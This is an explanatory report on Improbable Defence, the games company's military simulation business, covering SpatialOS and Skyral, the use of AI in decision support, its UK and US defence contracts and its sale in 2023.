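# Improbable Defence: how a games technology company entered military simulation

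## How Improbable came to set up a defence business

Improbable Defence was the defence and national security business of Improbable, a London company that made its name with software for very large online games. It built simulated worlds in which armed forces could train, plan and test decisions, and it sold them to the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) and to customers in the United States. Improbable closed the American business in December 2022 and six months later agreed to sell the rest to a group of investors under NOIA Capital, a Luxembourg firm that invests family money. The business survives as a separate company, Skyral, which raised £15 million in 2025. *Nick Blair seeks $200m for pre-launch defence-tech startup Pyra* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Skyral belongs to a consortium seeking a contract worth roughly £2 billion to train the British Army.

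Herman Narula and Rob Whitehead, both Cambridge computer science graduates, started Improbable in 2012 with Peter Lipka. They wanted game worlds far larger than a single server could run, which thousands of players could share and which would keep changing while any one of them was away. To do this they built SpatialOS, a platform that spreads one simulated world across many computers. Software that can track many interacting players and objects can, at least in principle, do the same for cars in a city or vehicles on a battlefield, and public bodies took an interest early. The parent company has since changed its business. *Venture builder Improbable backs AI business messaging app with $10M* (Tech.eu, 2026) describes it as a venture builder, a firm that starts and funds other companies.

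### What a synthetic environment is

Joe Robinson, who ran the defence business, described its product, a synthetic environment, as "a very realistic virtual representation of any real operating environment" in a podcast interview with the defence publisher Janes. People use it to train, to plan and to test a strategy before they carry it out. The software connects models of terrain, military units, power grids, telephone networks and civilian populations that would otherwise run separately, so that an event in one affects the others. Robinson gave the example of a tank shell that hits a broadband hub. The district loses its internet, and it may also lose electricity if a building falls on a power line. The people who live there, now cut off, start to behave differently, and soldiers in the exercise have to deal with all of these effects.

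Companies that sell this kind of software use several related terms. A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. Military staff use wargames to find flaws in a plan. Collective training exercises a whole unit together, including its commander, while individual training teaches one soldier one skill. Live, virtual and constructive training combines real troops in the field (live), people in simulators (virtual) and computer-controlled forces (constructive). Robinson described a soldier on patrol on Salisbury Plain, the army's big training area in southern England, who sees the simulated part of the battle through a headset.

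A digital twin is a computer model of a particular real system, such as a port or a power network, that is updated with incoming data to match the original. The line between a digital twin and a synthetic environment is blurry. An exercise can take place in an invented country, with no original to match. But Robinson expected training worlds to take in more and more live data, until a unit would be practising in a copy of the place where it was about to deploy. Stanciuc describes Skyral's present business as "strategic digital twins", so the terminology has changed more than the product.

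The armed forces had long used simulation. Rob Solly, who directed Improbable's research partnerships in defence, told the journalist Andrew Tunnicliffe that the MoD was probably already the largest user of synthetic environments in the British government, with uses ranging from flight simulators for pilots to models for testing tactics. Solly thought the older simulations worked well for limited numbers of ships, tanks and aircraft, but poorly for human behaviour and the ways military action and civilian life affect each other. Improbable, whose business was crowded virtual worlds, could plausibly claim to help in those areas.

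### Government work before 2018

Improbable's earliest government job with a known date was in early 2016, when the UK government used SpatialOS to simulate every node on the internet to see how a large cyberattack or natural disaster would affect network traffic. Bloomberg's March 2018 article, *Startup With U.S., U.K. Defense Links Backs Founder Behind Xbox’s Halo Franchise*, gave the purpose of the exercise but no findings. The article is good evidence that someone in government was curious about the platform, but it doesn't show how well the simulation matched the real internet.

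Innovate UK, the agency that funds innovation in British business, supported a civilian use of Improbable's technology. Its case study *Improbable* (2016) records a £3.2 million award to Improbable and its partner Immense Simulations for modelling the connected transport system of the future with simulated worlds. By October 2016, the agency had also listed defence among the fields that SpatialOS might transform, along with city management, economics and entertainment.

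According to a federal procurement database that Bloomberg consulted, the US Army gave Improbable a $5.8 million contract for "defense R&D" and "engineering development", and this contract supplied most of the company's revenue up to May 2017. Sales for the year to that date were £7.8 million. The contract was worth about £4.5 million at the exchange rates of the time, or nearly three fifths of the year's sales if all of it fell in that year. The database labels refer to development work and don't show that the Army had bought a finished training system. By March 2018 Improbable had also opened an office in Washington to seek more American government business.

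Defence was an odd business for a games company to enter, but Narula did not present it as a change of direction. He told Bloomberg that games were still the main focus, that he believed in "a trillion-dollar games industry", and that the company would never match Google's success by concentrating on business uses. But a game often takes three to five years to get from conception to wide use, so most of the deals Improbable had signed with studios would not bring in revenue for a while, and none of the biggest publishers had signed. A government research contract pays while the work is going on. Narula did not give that as a reason for pursuing defence, but it helps explain why a company with so little interest in business customers opened an office in Washington.

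### The founding date

In the press release on the sale (Improbable, 2023), Lipka, by then chief operating officer, said Improbable had started its defence business in 2018 and grown it until Skyral, its platform for building synthetic environments, was "a proven capability".

Robinson remembered the work starting before 2018. He told Janes that he had joined "about five or six years ago", just as the company "had started to look at applications for our technology beyond gaming". In the same conversation he spoke of the UK's defence and security industrial strategy, published in March 2021, as recently launched. Counting back from then puts his arrival in 2015 or 2016. He may have been speaking loosely, but his estimate would have to be off by at least two years for him to have joined in 2018, and the internet simulation and the Army contract also support an earlier date.

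Tunnicliffe dates Improbable's close work with the MoD to 2018, when the two began to explore what synthetic environments could do for tactical training and for operational and strategic planning. (The article is an interview with Solly, so the company may have supplied this date too.) Caitlin Dohrman, who would later run the American subsidiary, joined that year. Improbable also appeared for the first time in 2018 at I/ITSEC, the annual military simulation trade show in Orlando, Florida. Shephard Media's *I/ITSEC 2018* (2018) reported that the company was showing SpatialOS as a "synthetic training environment", which was also the US Army's name for its own programme of shared virtual training. The headline described Improbable as "supporting" the Army's efforts, with the quotation marks in the original.

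The software shown in Orlando was the same SpatialOS, though, and the US Army had been a paying customer since before May 2017. Improbable's defence work therefore began before 2018, although that year is a reasonable date for the start of defence as a distinct business with the MoD as a customer.

If the business began in 2018, as Lipka claimed, Improbable sold it after five years, which is fast for a new supplier in a field where programmes are slow. Counting from Robinson's arrival, it took seven or eight years, with an Army development contract near the start. Lipka may have chosen 2018 partly because of what Improbable was selling in 2023. The company no longer had its American arm, and the contracts on offer included those with the MoD, so a history that began with the MoD suited the sale better than one that began with the US Army. This is a guess, as Lipka gave no reason for the date.

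### The people in charge

Robinson, who was chief executive of Improbable Defence by November 2020, had spent ten years in the MoD and the British Army before he joined. His background shows best in the difficulties he raised with his own product, which a games studio would have had trouble discovering. He told Janes that a battle group commander may get to deploy the whole force only at a few big training events, and does not want to be in dire trouble half an hour after the start. A simulation that introduces all the complexity of a real war at once can therefore spoil the exercise, so trainers need to increase the difficulty gradually. Robinson also thought that when a project could not get the data it needed from government departments, the cause was often security policy and culture, and seldom the technology.

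Lincoln Wallen was chief technology officer of Improbable as a whole. His role in the defence business was to serve with Robinson on the board of the American subsidiary, where he represented the parent company's engineering side.

Dohrman ran that subsidiary, Improbable LLC, as president and general manager. According to *Caitlin Dohrman*, a profile by the Washington think tank CNAS, she took a degree in computer engineering and a master's in systems engineering, worked as a systems engineer and programme manager, and then spent seven years at Palantir, the American data-analysis company. There she was responsible for the national security portfolio and helped to build Gotham and Foundry, Palantir's two main platforms. Palantir had got into defence and intelligence agencies by selling them general-purpose software, and Improbable hoped to do much the same with simulation.

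Solly joined in March 2021. He had headed the Defence and Security Analysis Division at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the MoD's research arm, so he knew the people whose approval a new kind of military model would need. Robinson said in 2021 that Improbable had been working with the laboratory's scientists for a couple of years on ways to show decision-makers how uncertain a model's results are.

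### The American board

In November 2020 Improbable LLC appointed three former senior officials to its board of managers, its equivalent of a board of directors. Halldale's *Outside Managers Join US Defense Business* (2020) describes their careers. The chair, James Miller, had been Under Secretary of Defense for Policy from 2012 to 2014, the chief civilian adviser to the Secretary of Defense on strategy and operations. Michael Vickers had been Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and, before that, the assistant secretary responsible for special operations. Deborah Lee James had been Secretary of the Air Force, overseeing 660,000 people and a budget of almost $140 billion, and had also run a $2 billion division of the contractor SAIC. Her Defense Business Board biography, *Deborah Lee James*, also lists her as an ordinary member of Improbable's board.

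All three had worked in the Pentagon, and two also sat on the boards of established defence companies, Vickers at BAE Systems and James at Textron. A few months later, Robinson complained to Janes that British supply chains centre on "two or three big primes" and stifle smaller firms. (A prime contractor holds the main contract with a defence ministry and manages the subcontractors.) Yet his own company had turned to people from the established industry for help entering the US defence market.

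In the fuller text of the announcement in HSToday, Robinson said the new members were appointed because their expertise would guide the American operations and put the company in a position to support the Department of Defense. American security rules provide another reason. A company that does classified work needs a facility clearance, an official approval to handle secret material. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that a company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) cannot have one until it takes measures to contain that influence. The U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments* assigns one of these graded measures, the Special Security Agreement, to companies that a foreign entity owns or controls, and notes that it limits access. Under such an agreement, outside directors must outnumber inside directors, according to slides from NDIA, the American defence industry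 association. For the related arrangement for minority owners, the same slides define outside directors as disinterested US citizens who hold clearances and have the government's approval.

Improbable's American arm had a Special Security Agreement, according to a company job advertisement, *Security and Compliance Lead*. The advertised officer would maintain the company's facility clearance, oversee compliance with the agreement and advise the board's Government Security Committee. The agreement came with three plans, covering operations with affiliated companies, electronic communications and the control of technology. Their titles suggest that the American company had to limit its daily dealings with its parent in London, which was awkward because its main asset was the parent's software.

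If the company wanted a clearance on these terms, the rules called for a board with a strong outside element. It is less certain that they prompted the appointments of November 2020, because the advertisement is undated and neither version of the announcement mentions an agreement. The board was also evenly split, with three outside members (Miller, James and Vickers) and three from the company (Robinson, Wallen and Dohrman). The outsiders outnumbered the inside directors only if Dohrman, as head of the American company, did not count as one, which is plausible because she did not represent the parent.

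A fourth former official, Michael Kratsios, joined later. In his 2025 questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee, he listed a seat on the board of managers of Improbable U.S. Defense & National Security, as the subsidiary was then called, only for 2022. He had been chief technology officer of the United States and, in 2020 and 2021, acting Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, overseeing a research budget of about $60 billion. On 9 December 2022, the subsidiary's employees began to post on social media that they were leaving, Shephard Media reported in *Improbable closes US defence business*.

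## The simulation platform and its use of AI

ADS, the trade association for British aerospace and defence companies, described the work of Improbable's defence unit as adapting and extending SpatialOS. In a 2019 presentation to NATO, Improbable explained how SpatialOS worked and what it could not yet do.

### How SpatialOS runs one world on many computers

Everything in a SpatialOS world, such as a tank, a civilian or a telephone mast, is an entity. Each entity consists of components that each hold one kind of information, such as position, remaining fuel or whether the lights are on. Separate programs called workers run the simulation. One worker might calculate how vehicles move in the north of a city while another does the same for the south, and a third might choose destinations for the civilian drivers.

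SpatialOS gives authority over a component to at most one worker at a time, and only that worker can change it. This prevents two workers from setting conflicting positions for the same tank. Because authority applies to each component separately and not to the whole entity, one worker can control the tank's position while another controls its fuel. When the tank drives south across the boundary, authority over its position passes to the southern worker, which continues from the last recorded value.

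Workers also need data about things they do not control. For example, the northern worker cannot calculate a collision without the other vehicle's position. But sending all the data to every worker would overload the network, so each one receives only the data it has subscribed to, mostly about what is nearby.

In a hypothetical world of 10,000 entities, updating each entity about every other one takes 10,000 × 9,999 updates per simulation cycle, or about 100 million. If each entity receives updates about only its 50 nearest neighbours, the total is 10,000 × 50, or 500,000, which is about 200 times smaller. Doubling the number of entities roughly quadruples the first total but only doubles the second.

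The saving depends on most things affecting only what is nearby, which is true of a crowd in a street and of most games. War has more exceptions. A radar may track an aircraft hundreds of kilometres away, and a damaged power station can cut power to a distant town. Workers can declare an interest in distant things too, but each such interest reduces the saving.

Improbable showed that the design could handle large numbers of entities at the I/ITSEC trade show in 2018, where it ran more than 1.5 million in one simulation. Visitors watched through VBS3, a desktop training package that armed forces already used. According to BISim (2018), which makes VBS3, the entities were "AI-powered" cars, aircraft and people going about their daily activities. This was a sales demonstration, and the number of entities does not show how sensibly they behaved.

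Calls for large-scale simulation date back to at least 1994, when a workshop paper quoted in Swan's *The Trend Toward Common Architectures* called for 100,000 entities from 50 sites. Kogler (2021), of the rival company MAK Technologies, listed Improbable among "many proven examples" of network designs that could reach scale, along with an older military standard and a system called Legion, credited with 3.8 million entities. Praise from a competitor is decent evidence that SpatialOS worked at scale, but the list also shows that other designs could do the same. Kogler also thought most attention so far had gone to the network, which is a separate layer from the software that models weapons, weather and terrain.

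### From a tank shell to a population

Improbable's more distinctive promise was to link models of different kinds, as in Robinson's example of a tank shell that hits a broadband hub. Robinson did not go into the details, but on SpatialOS a worker that handles weapons might mark the hub as destroyed. A telecoms model, which is set up to receive changes to the hub, then cuts off every building the hub serves. A population model receives the news of the lost connections and changes what the residents do. Some stay at home, while others go out to look for news and meet the soldiers in the exercise in the street.

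Robinson told Janes that broadband networks and power grids are "relatively well understood". An engineer with an accurate map of the cables can work out which homes lose their connection. How people will react to the loss is much more of a guess, though it is what a commander most wants to know. Robinson said only that there are models of how such events can nudge a population in one direction or another, and Solly thought older simulations handled human behaviour poorly.

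Robinson did not think this mattered much for training. The models "don't need to be super accurate", he said, because troops who have never had to deal with an internet failure gain from any reasonable version of one. That seems right, since soldiers facing a simulated crowd twice the size of a real one still practise dealing with a crowd. Accuracy matters more when a headquarters is choosing between two real plans, because the size of the crowd may decide which plan is better.

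The most convincing use Robinson described, which requires no theory of society, is rehearsing real operational plans. Planners write a plan, and a unit in the next room rehearses it in a simulator. The unit finds that the vehicles cannot arrive on time, or that the gunner is not qualified on the heavy machine gun, and the planners correct the plan.

### The gaps Improbable admitted

In its 2019 presentation, Improbable acknowledged that SpatialOS had no built-in simulation time and no repeatable runs. SpatialOS was not directly compatible with DIS and HLA, the two main military standards for connecting simulators. Secure and disconnected sites also had requirements that a cloud platform for games had never had to meet.

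A multiplayer game runs in real time because people are playing it. Analysts want a separate simulation clock that they can speed up, so they can see how a week of fighting might turn out before the week has passed. They also want the same starting conditions to produce the same result. This is hard to arrange across many computers, because messages may arrive in a different order from one run to the next, and a small early difference can grow. If one plan then does slightly better than another, the analyst cannot tell whether the plan or the message order was responsible. Analysts can get around this by running each plan many times and comparing the averages, but they still cannot replay an unusual run to explain it.

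Robinson told the defence publisher Monch (2022) that Improbable's software could simulate a week "in a matter of hours or minutes". He did not say how large or detailed a world it could simulate at that speed, or whether SpatialOS itself controlled the faster clock. Evidence that Improbable achieved repeatable runs is harder to find.

The compatibility problem existed before Improbable. Under DIS (Distributed Interactive Simulation), each simulator sends messages in a fixed format about its own vehicles and weapons, and all the others on the network read them. Under HLA (High Level Architecture), the simulators share a description of the objects in the exercise and connect through a program called a run-time infrastructure, which delivers data only to the simulators that have subscribed to it. HLA also has rules for keeping clocks in step and for passing control of an object's attributes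 between simulators. SpatialOS's ideas of interest and authority resemble HLA's subscriptions and control of attributes, so military engineers would have recognised them.

Improbable was bringing a third system to armed forces that already owned simulators built to these standards and were going to keep them. The trade publication Defence and Security reported that British forces needed gateways, which translate between systems, to connect HLA simulators to DIS ones, and often needed more software to connect incompatible versions of HLA's infrastructure. One interviewee said that even if Britain moved every simulator to the new standard overnight, it would still have to connect to other nations that used DIS.

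The 2018 demonstration had connected SpatialOS to VBS3, which showed that it could work with an existing simulator but not that it supported a standard. Whether it did still seemed unclear in August 2020, when Halldale's *Improbable Secures Pathfinder Technology Demonstrator Contract with British Army* (2020) reported that the Army and Improbable would "explore the technical possibilities for realism, scale and interoperability". The following year Robinson told Janes that partners could use Improbable's models while keeping their simulators and desktop battle software. Improbable had probably built gateways to DIS or HLA by then, since this would have been difficult to offer without them, but Robinson did not mention either standard.

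The evidence is better for secure sites. Defence Digital's *Improbable Defence and D2S* (2022) records that Improbable deployed and demonstrated "a complex synthetic environment application" on D2S, the MoD's own service for building and running software, which was designed around the ministry's security needs. But D2S was still in private beta, open to a limited number of early users. The MoD meant it to work at several security classifications, and the announcement does not give the one at which Improbable's demonstration ran.

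For disconnected sites, Robinson spoke of a "cloud in a box", a portable set of computers that a headquarters could take to the front. He called getting the software to work in the field the "final frontier", and said that bandwidth, data and rugged equipment would always be more difficult there than in a training centre.

### What Skyral added

The application on D2S used Skyral, which Improbable formally launched in the summer of 2022. Skyral was meant to help many organisations build a simulated world, while SpatialOS is software for running one. ADS's *Improbable launches Skyral platform* (2022) described Skyral as a software development platform made up of tools, technologies and services from Improbable and its partners. The announcement did not explain how much of SpatialOS remained in Skyral.

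The main addition was a marketplace, Skyral Exchange, where developers could find models and data and combine them into a new synthetic environment. Solly argued for it in his interview with Tunnicliffe by saying that the MoD had usually ordered each synthetic environment as a separate, complete package, from the underlying software to the terrain, and had therefore paid several times for the same or very similar content. With a marketplace, developers could reuse a model of a port from a naval planning tool in an army exercise.

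Robinson compared this arrangement to Apple's iPhone and App Store, and called the analogy "useful but imprecise". One important difference is that apps usually work independently of each other, while a model of a power grid has to be compatible with the model of the telephone network that depends on it. If one model measures time in minutes and the other in days, or they divide the city into different districts, someone has to reconcile them before their combined results are meaningful. A marketplace makes models easier to find, but much of the work of combining them remains.

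It is unclear how much time Skyral was saving by then. Robinson had told Janes in 2021 that the platform could upgrade a training scenario in weeks rather than the years it had once taken. Solly, speaking after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, said that creating a synthetic environment for a specific purpose "currently takes years" and that the goal was weeks or even days. Both may be right, since changing an existing scenario is easier than building a new environment. But customers who wanted an environment for a new crisis needed it built at the speed Solly still described as a goal.

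### What "AI" meant in the product

Much of what Improbable sold as AI-enabled decision support was repeated simulation. Staff enter a course of action, the software runs it under many different assumptions about factors like the weather or the enemy's response, and staff compare the results with those of other plans. Robinson spoke of running thousands of choices. Improbable was to explore a planning tool for the Royal Navy that would also take in data feeds, so that the assumptions could be updated as events unfolded.

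Improbable could add Bayesian inference, a method of revising a probability as evidence arrives. Suppose planners put the chance of a district's residents fleeing at 30%, then receive a report of heavy traffic on the road out. They estimate an 80% chance of such traffic if people are fleeing and a 20% chance if they are not. The revised probability is (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%. But if the road is busy half the time even when nobody is fleeing, the 20% should have been 50%, and the answer drops to about 41%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well somebody knows the district.

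Machine learning could also help to choose which simulations to run. In an interview with the journalist Norbert Neumann, Robinson contrasted active learning with the standard Monte Carlo method, which draws many sets of values from a fixed distribution, runs the model on all of them and then examines the results. Active learning runs the model once and uses the result to pick the next set of values. If a plan fails only when a convoy leaves within a certain half hour, active learning can concentrate runs around that time and waste fewer on the rest of the day. Robinson said this "could" enable machine learning to help customers make operational decisions, which sounds more like research than a finished feature.

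Other AI methods supplied the simulated world with people and events. Robinson told Neumann that an environment could include a population of AI agents whose behaviour and political sentiment came from software that reads large amounts of text, such as news and intelligence reports. The British company Adarga supplied software for the Single Synthetic Environment, the demonstrator Improbable was developing with UK Strategic Command. The software detects events in text, works out where they happened and passes them on in real time. A news story about a closed bridge could therefore close the bridge in the simulation, even if the story was false, unless somebody checked it.

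Text is also an uneven record of a population. Kyle McGroaty of Janes told Robinson that less than 3% of Twitter posts could be located in any meaningful way, and wondered how anyone could be confident about times and places drawn from such data. Robinson answered by describing ways to make software reliable and assumptions visible, which are useful but do not make the sample more representative.

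*Navigating complexity* (Nott and East, 2022) combines several of these methods in an imaginary case. Nott worked for IBM and East for Improbable, and their companies were planning to connect Skyral to an IBM data service. In the case, the IBM service alerts a commander to a rise in disinformation about a senior Taiwanese politician. A planner looks at where public feeling is strongest, then uses Skyral to simulate how news about Taiwan's president spreads under different conditions and how it affects different groups. The planner has to recommend a way to support positive sentiment towards the politician, so the software would help to influence a population as well as to understand it. Nott and East do not report the experiment's results or compare the simulated spread of news with a real case.

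### Whether the results could be trusted

Improbable was inconsistent about how closely its simulated worlds were supposed to match the real one. Robinson called them "very realistic" on the Janes podcast and spoke of "realistic representations" in an interview with Neumann. But when Neumann later asked about realism, Robinson objected to the word. "We're not trying to emulate the world", he said, and the test was whether a simulation was useful for the task. Christopher Harper, a retired air marshal who advised Improbable, wrote about the Single Synthetic Environment in *'Game out' decision making* (2020), an essay for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He described it as "probabilistically predictive" but no "magic box". Robinson told Monch that such an environment "doesn't predict the future" but can reveal the likely consequences of an action. In practice this is close to Harper's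 description, because a likely consequence is a prediction about what will happen if someone acts, and it can turn out to be wrong.

Usefulness is a reasonable standard, but it depends on what each model is for. Improbable therefore gave every model what Robinson called a passport. It records who owns the model, where its data comes from and whether it is suitable only for training or also for life-and-death decisions, which call for greater certainty. The passports were part of the explain-and-review framework, which came out of Improbable's work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on making uncertainty visible. Robinson thought this necessary because a precise probability can be "quite intoxicating" for a commander. He wanted experts on the system in question to be able to challenge the number, and the commander to remain free to ignore it.

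A model's passport is most useful when someone is about to use the model for the wrong purpose. The commercial case for the platform made such misuse more likely because it depended on reusing models. Robinson was enthusiastic about soldiers on Salisbury Plain using the same models that the UK's Permanent Joint Headquarters used to plan live operations. Yet he had also said that training models need not be very accurate. If staff followed the passports, they could use some models only for training, which would reduce the savings from reuse.

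Passports also describe models one at a time, while Improbable was selling combinations of them. A sound model of a power grid and a sound model of a crowd can still produce bad results together if they are linked incorrectly. Robinson said that a synthetic environment had an "audit chain" through which users could trace an outcome to its causes. An audit chain would help users find such a fault, but a surprising outcome is much easier to trace if the software can reproduce it, which SpatialOS could not guarantee in 2019. Robinson also accepted that nobody could yet remove all the bias from such a system, and that making it more complex would add more.

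The harder objection is that some simulations need knowledge that no one has. In August 2020 the Financial Times reported that the MoD wanted to speed up work on Improbable technology that would create a digital replica of the UK, according to the summary in Eponymous Pickle's *Digital Twins in Wargaming and Beyond* (2020). *Covid-19 crisis accelerates UK military’s push into virtual war gaming* (2020), from the London defence think tank RUSI (Royal United Services Institute), quotes a speaker in the coverage who said software is not enough to simulate a societal meltdown caused by the coronavirus: "you have to have the details on what would happen". Recording in a passport that a model of public panic rests on thin evidence would not supply better evidence.

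Improbable seems to have accepted much of this. It set up the Myridian programme with the Alan Turing Institute and six universities, partly to develop models of what Solly called "some of the most difficult aspects of human behaviour", including economic activity and the resilience of societies. The universities were also to contribute statistical techniques for calibrating and validating the models. Researchers calibrate a model by adjusting it until it reproduces past cases, then test it on cases they held back. There are plenty of cases for traffic and shopping, but few of a city losing its internet and electricity during a battle, and the people who live through one can seldom keep good records.

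## What the unit offered governments and which contracts it won

Improbable's argument to governments started from the problem Solly described, that the MoD bought each simulation as a separate package. Robinson told the journalist Harry Lye in October 2020 that simulations had traditionally suffered from "their inability to integrate models and data from multiple sources". Officers who practise against each threat separately don't see how a real opponent could combine them, for example by cutting off a port's electricity with a cyberattack, spreading a rumour about the cause and moving its ships while the port is closed.

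Improbable proposed one simulated world, open to many suppliers, that training, planning and policy staff could all use. Robinson promised Lye "huge efficiency savings" from sharing models between departments. Improbable's *Synthetic Environments*, a sponsored article, added that governments would be able to commission exactly what they needed instead of having to choose the best of what was on sale.

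The argument fitted British policy well. Multi-domain integration was the military's aim of coordinating action across land, sea, air, space and cyber, and UK Strategic Command was the part of the armed forces responsible for it. UK Strategic Command's *Multi-Domain Integration demystified* (2021) described single synthetic training environments as an important enabler of that aim, alongside the Digital Backbone, the ministry's planned infrastructure for sharing data. It also warned that technology alone would not be enough, because integration "requires behaviour change". (The UK now uses NATO's term, multi-domain operations.)

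In the United States, Improbable focused more on hostile acts short of open war. In a sponsored article in Defense One (2022), Dohrman called a synthetic environment "the only space" where cyber specialists could train alongside conventional troops. That is an exaggeration, but an army can't realistically switch off a real town's telephones for an exercise.

Improbable also commissioned the accountancy firm EY to value a platform approach across UK defence. According to Business in the News, EY estimated that it could bring benefits of more than £3 billion over ten years, including £1.3 billion in savings for the MoD. More than half of the claimed benefit was therefore not savings to the ministry, which makes it harder to check against a budget. The estimate also assumed that the approach would spread across defence.

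### Who would gain

Besides the armed forces, Improbable had to persuade model suppliers and integrators, the companies that assemble complete systems. Its platform would let model suppliers reach more customers. A university team with a good epidemic model, for example, seldom has the contacts to sell it to a defence ministry or the staff to adapt it to every simulator. Integrators would not have to build the underlying cloud software and could run older simulations beside new ones. In its interview with Monch, Improbable named BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin as the kind of company that could build on its platform.

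Improbable stood to gain the most. Robinson told Janes that customers were trusting Improbable "to be the broker really, and the integrator". A broker can earn money from many projects without building every model, and becomes hard to replace once those projects depend on it.

Prime contractors had a reason to be careful about building on Improbable's platform. Improbable also offered to deliver complete synthetic environments, so they might be relying on a competitor. The ministry would become less dependent on the primes but more dependent on Improbable. Improbable said its open approach would avoid lock-in, but being able to replace any model on the platform did not mean the ministry could replace the platform itself.

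### The British contracts

Improbable began work on the Single Synthetic Environment (SSE) for UK Strategic Command in May 2019. CAE, a Canadian simulation company, helped set it up. The SSE was a technology demonstrator, meant to test whether an idea works without committing the customer to buy it for regular use. Halldale's *Developing SSE Technology Demonstrator for UK Strategic Command* (2020) reported that the first twelve-month contract produced a prototype covering land, sea and air, with some aspects of space, cyber and the information environment. The prototype combined models of weather, terrain and infrastructure with models of social, political and economic systems.

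In November 2020 Improbable announced a second-year contract to turn the prototype into a cloud-based planning tool. Military staff worked in the same team as Improbable's developers so users could guide the design. Strategic Command also planned to find out whether industry was ready to support "a potential SSE programme".

CAE stayed on under a subcontract of undisclosed value, according to Shephard's *CAE maintains involvement with evolving SSE Technology Demonstrator*. Its British managing director, Andrew Naismith, said the partners were showing that technology could now "replicate the scale and complexity of the real world", but Robinson denied trying to emulate the world. ADS Advance's *Adarga awarded Improbable contract to support UK Strategic Command SSE demonstrator* (2020) reported that Adarga joined for the second year with its event-detection software.

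The British Army had meanwhile hired Improbable for a "pathfinder", an early project meant to inform the larger Collective Training Transformation Programme, the Army's plan to modernise the training of whole units. Robinson told Lye that the pathfinder would run from June 2020 to July 2021. Major-General Bobby Walton-Knight, the programme's director, told Defence Online that it would "demonstrate a future immersive yet cost efficient training environment" for everything from national resilience to war. The Army hoped eventually to have its own fully operational SSE, combining live, virtual and constructive training.

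The Strategic Command contract was reportedly worth £11.5 million and the Army contract £2.3 million. The same reports date both to 2019, but the Army contract dates from 2020. The announcements did not give a value for either contract, and no known official notice confirms the amounts. Even if the £11.5 million figure is correct, it is unclear whether it paid for one year of the demonstrator or two.

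In October 2021 Improbable won a contract to build a digital twin of the MoD's global communications and computer network. Defence Digital, the part of Strategic Command that runs the ministry's information technology, awarded the contract after two ten-week pilots. Ebbutt, in *Digital Twin network selected for UK MoD's IT infrastructure*, reported that the work would take two years and was understood to be worth "multimillions" of pounds. Engineers would test upgrades on the model first to see how they affected the rest of the network, and the ministry could use the results when deciding what equipment to buy.

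According to Army Technology, the twin ran on the platform that Improbable had developed with Strategic Command, so the SSE work had a second use. The network was also much easier to model than a society at war, because the ministry owned it and its engineers could measure the traffic and compare the twin's predictions with what happened after an upgrade. In that respect the job was closer to the internet simulation of 2016 than to Robinson's tank shell.

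The Royal Navy contract for a planning tool, the Maritime Operational Decision Support Tool, followed in 2022 through a partner, VIMA. But ADS reported that the work would concentrate on "mapping out where Synthetic Environments can be used in future", which sounds more like a study than a tool ready for use in a headquarters.

By October 2022 Improbable had also run its Skyral demonstration on D2S. Defence Digital described Improbable as an early user exchanging lessons with the ministry. The trial was useful preparation for a sale, since the ministry can more easily adopt software that runs on its own service. The ministry did not say that any military unit had begun using the application.

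### American work

Robinson told Janes in 2021 that the defence business was active in the United States and growing quickly, but documented American contracts from 2019 to 2022 are hard to find. The early US Army development contract is the only one with a known value.

It is also unclear what part, if any, Improbable played in Project Convergence 2022, the US Army's main experimentation exercise. Dstl's *UK scientists support British Army in US experiment in California* describes an event with several thousand American, British and Australian personnel, meant to work out how the allies would fight across all domains, the problem Improbable said it could help with. Taking part would have been good publicity but would not show that the Army had bought anything.

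The larger prize was the Army's Synthetic Training Environment, the programme whose name Improbable had borrowed for its trade-show display in 2018. In NTSA's *How Interconnected, Simulated Worlds Could Transform Military Training*, Bob Kleinhample of Improbable said that realistic practice works "like muscle memory". The article also reported that Bohemia Interactive Simulations (BISim), the maker of VBS3, was developing technology for the Army's programme. It appeared on 23 November 2022, sixteen days before the American subsidiary's employees began posting that they were leaving.

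### What the contracts prove

The best evidence in Improbable's favour is that customers returned. Strategic Command paid for a second year of the SSE, and Defence Digital moved from two short pilots to a two-year contract. But Defence Digital is part of Strategic Command, so both renewals and the D2S trial came from the one command whose job was integration. The Army and the Navy each paid for exploratory work, but neither is known to have placed a larger order with Improbable before the sale.

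None of these projects is documented as being in regular use. The digital twin came closest, since Defence Digital wanted it for running and upgrading a working network, but it is not publicly known whether Defence Digital's engineers came to rely on it.

The MoD does not appear to have published an evaluation of any of the trials, and no audit report or measured results from users have come to light. Halldale's report of the second SSE contract mentions the "successful completion" of the first, which suggests Improbable delivered the prototype but doesn't show whether officers made better plans with it. The ministry could have tested this by giving two headquarters the same problem, only one of them with the software, and comparing the time they took and the mistakes they made.

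The closest Robinson came to reporting a user result was telling Janes that it was satisfying to hear that a job of five or six hours now took half an hour. He did not name the user or the job. He also said that Improbable had digitised the entire military planning process, from the first study of a situation to the final wargame. Digitising a slow paper process could well save that much time, which would be a real benefit but would not require a simulated population. Military trials often stay unpublished, so the lack of results is not evidence that the software failed.

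### Why trials did not become programmes

Robinson told Janes that defence organisations had become comfortable with "failing fast", which means trying software cheaply and dropping what does not work, but were much less prepared for a trial that went very well. A senior officer might see a demonstration and want the product, but the organisation often had no process for buying it, paying for it over many years and supplying it to other units. Robinson described this as a problem of exploiting "catastrophic success". He called the gap the "valley of death", a common term for the stage between a working prototype and a lasting order.

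This theory is convenient for a supplier because it blames the buyer. It also depends on the trials having succeeded, which outsiders cannot check without results. But Kyle McGroaty of Janes, who was not selling simulations, agreed that defence had plenty of innovation centres and few "adoption centers". Strategic Command's demonstrator was also in its second year before anyone knew whether a programme would follow.

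The gap was probably wider for Improbable than for a company selling one simulator. A single air base can show whether a flight simulator is worth buying. Improbable's promised savings would appear only when more customers reused the same models, so a trial with one customer could not demonstrate them. The first customer would bear most of the cost while later ones saved money, so each branch of the forces had some reason to let another go first.

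Military culture was another obstacle. Trainers work through a list of objectives that a unit has to complete, and Robinson admitted that too much complexity too soon "can run counter to the culture". A battle group stopped by an unexpected riot may learn something valuable but miss the river crossing it came to practise. Robinson proposed raising the difficulty gradually, which makes the product easier to accept but also makes the early exercises more like the ones it was supposed to replace.

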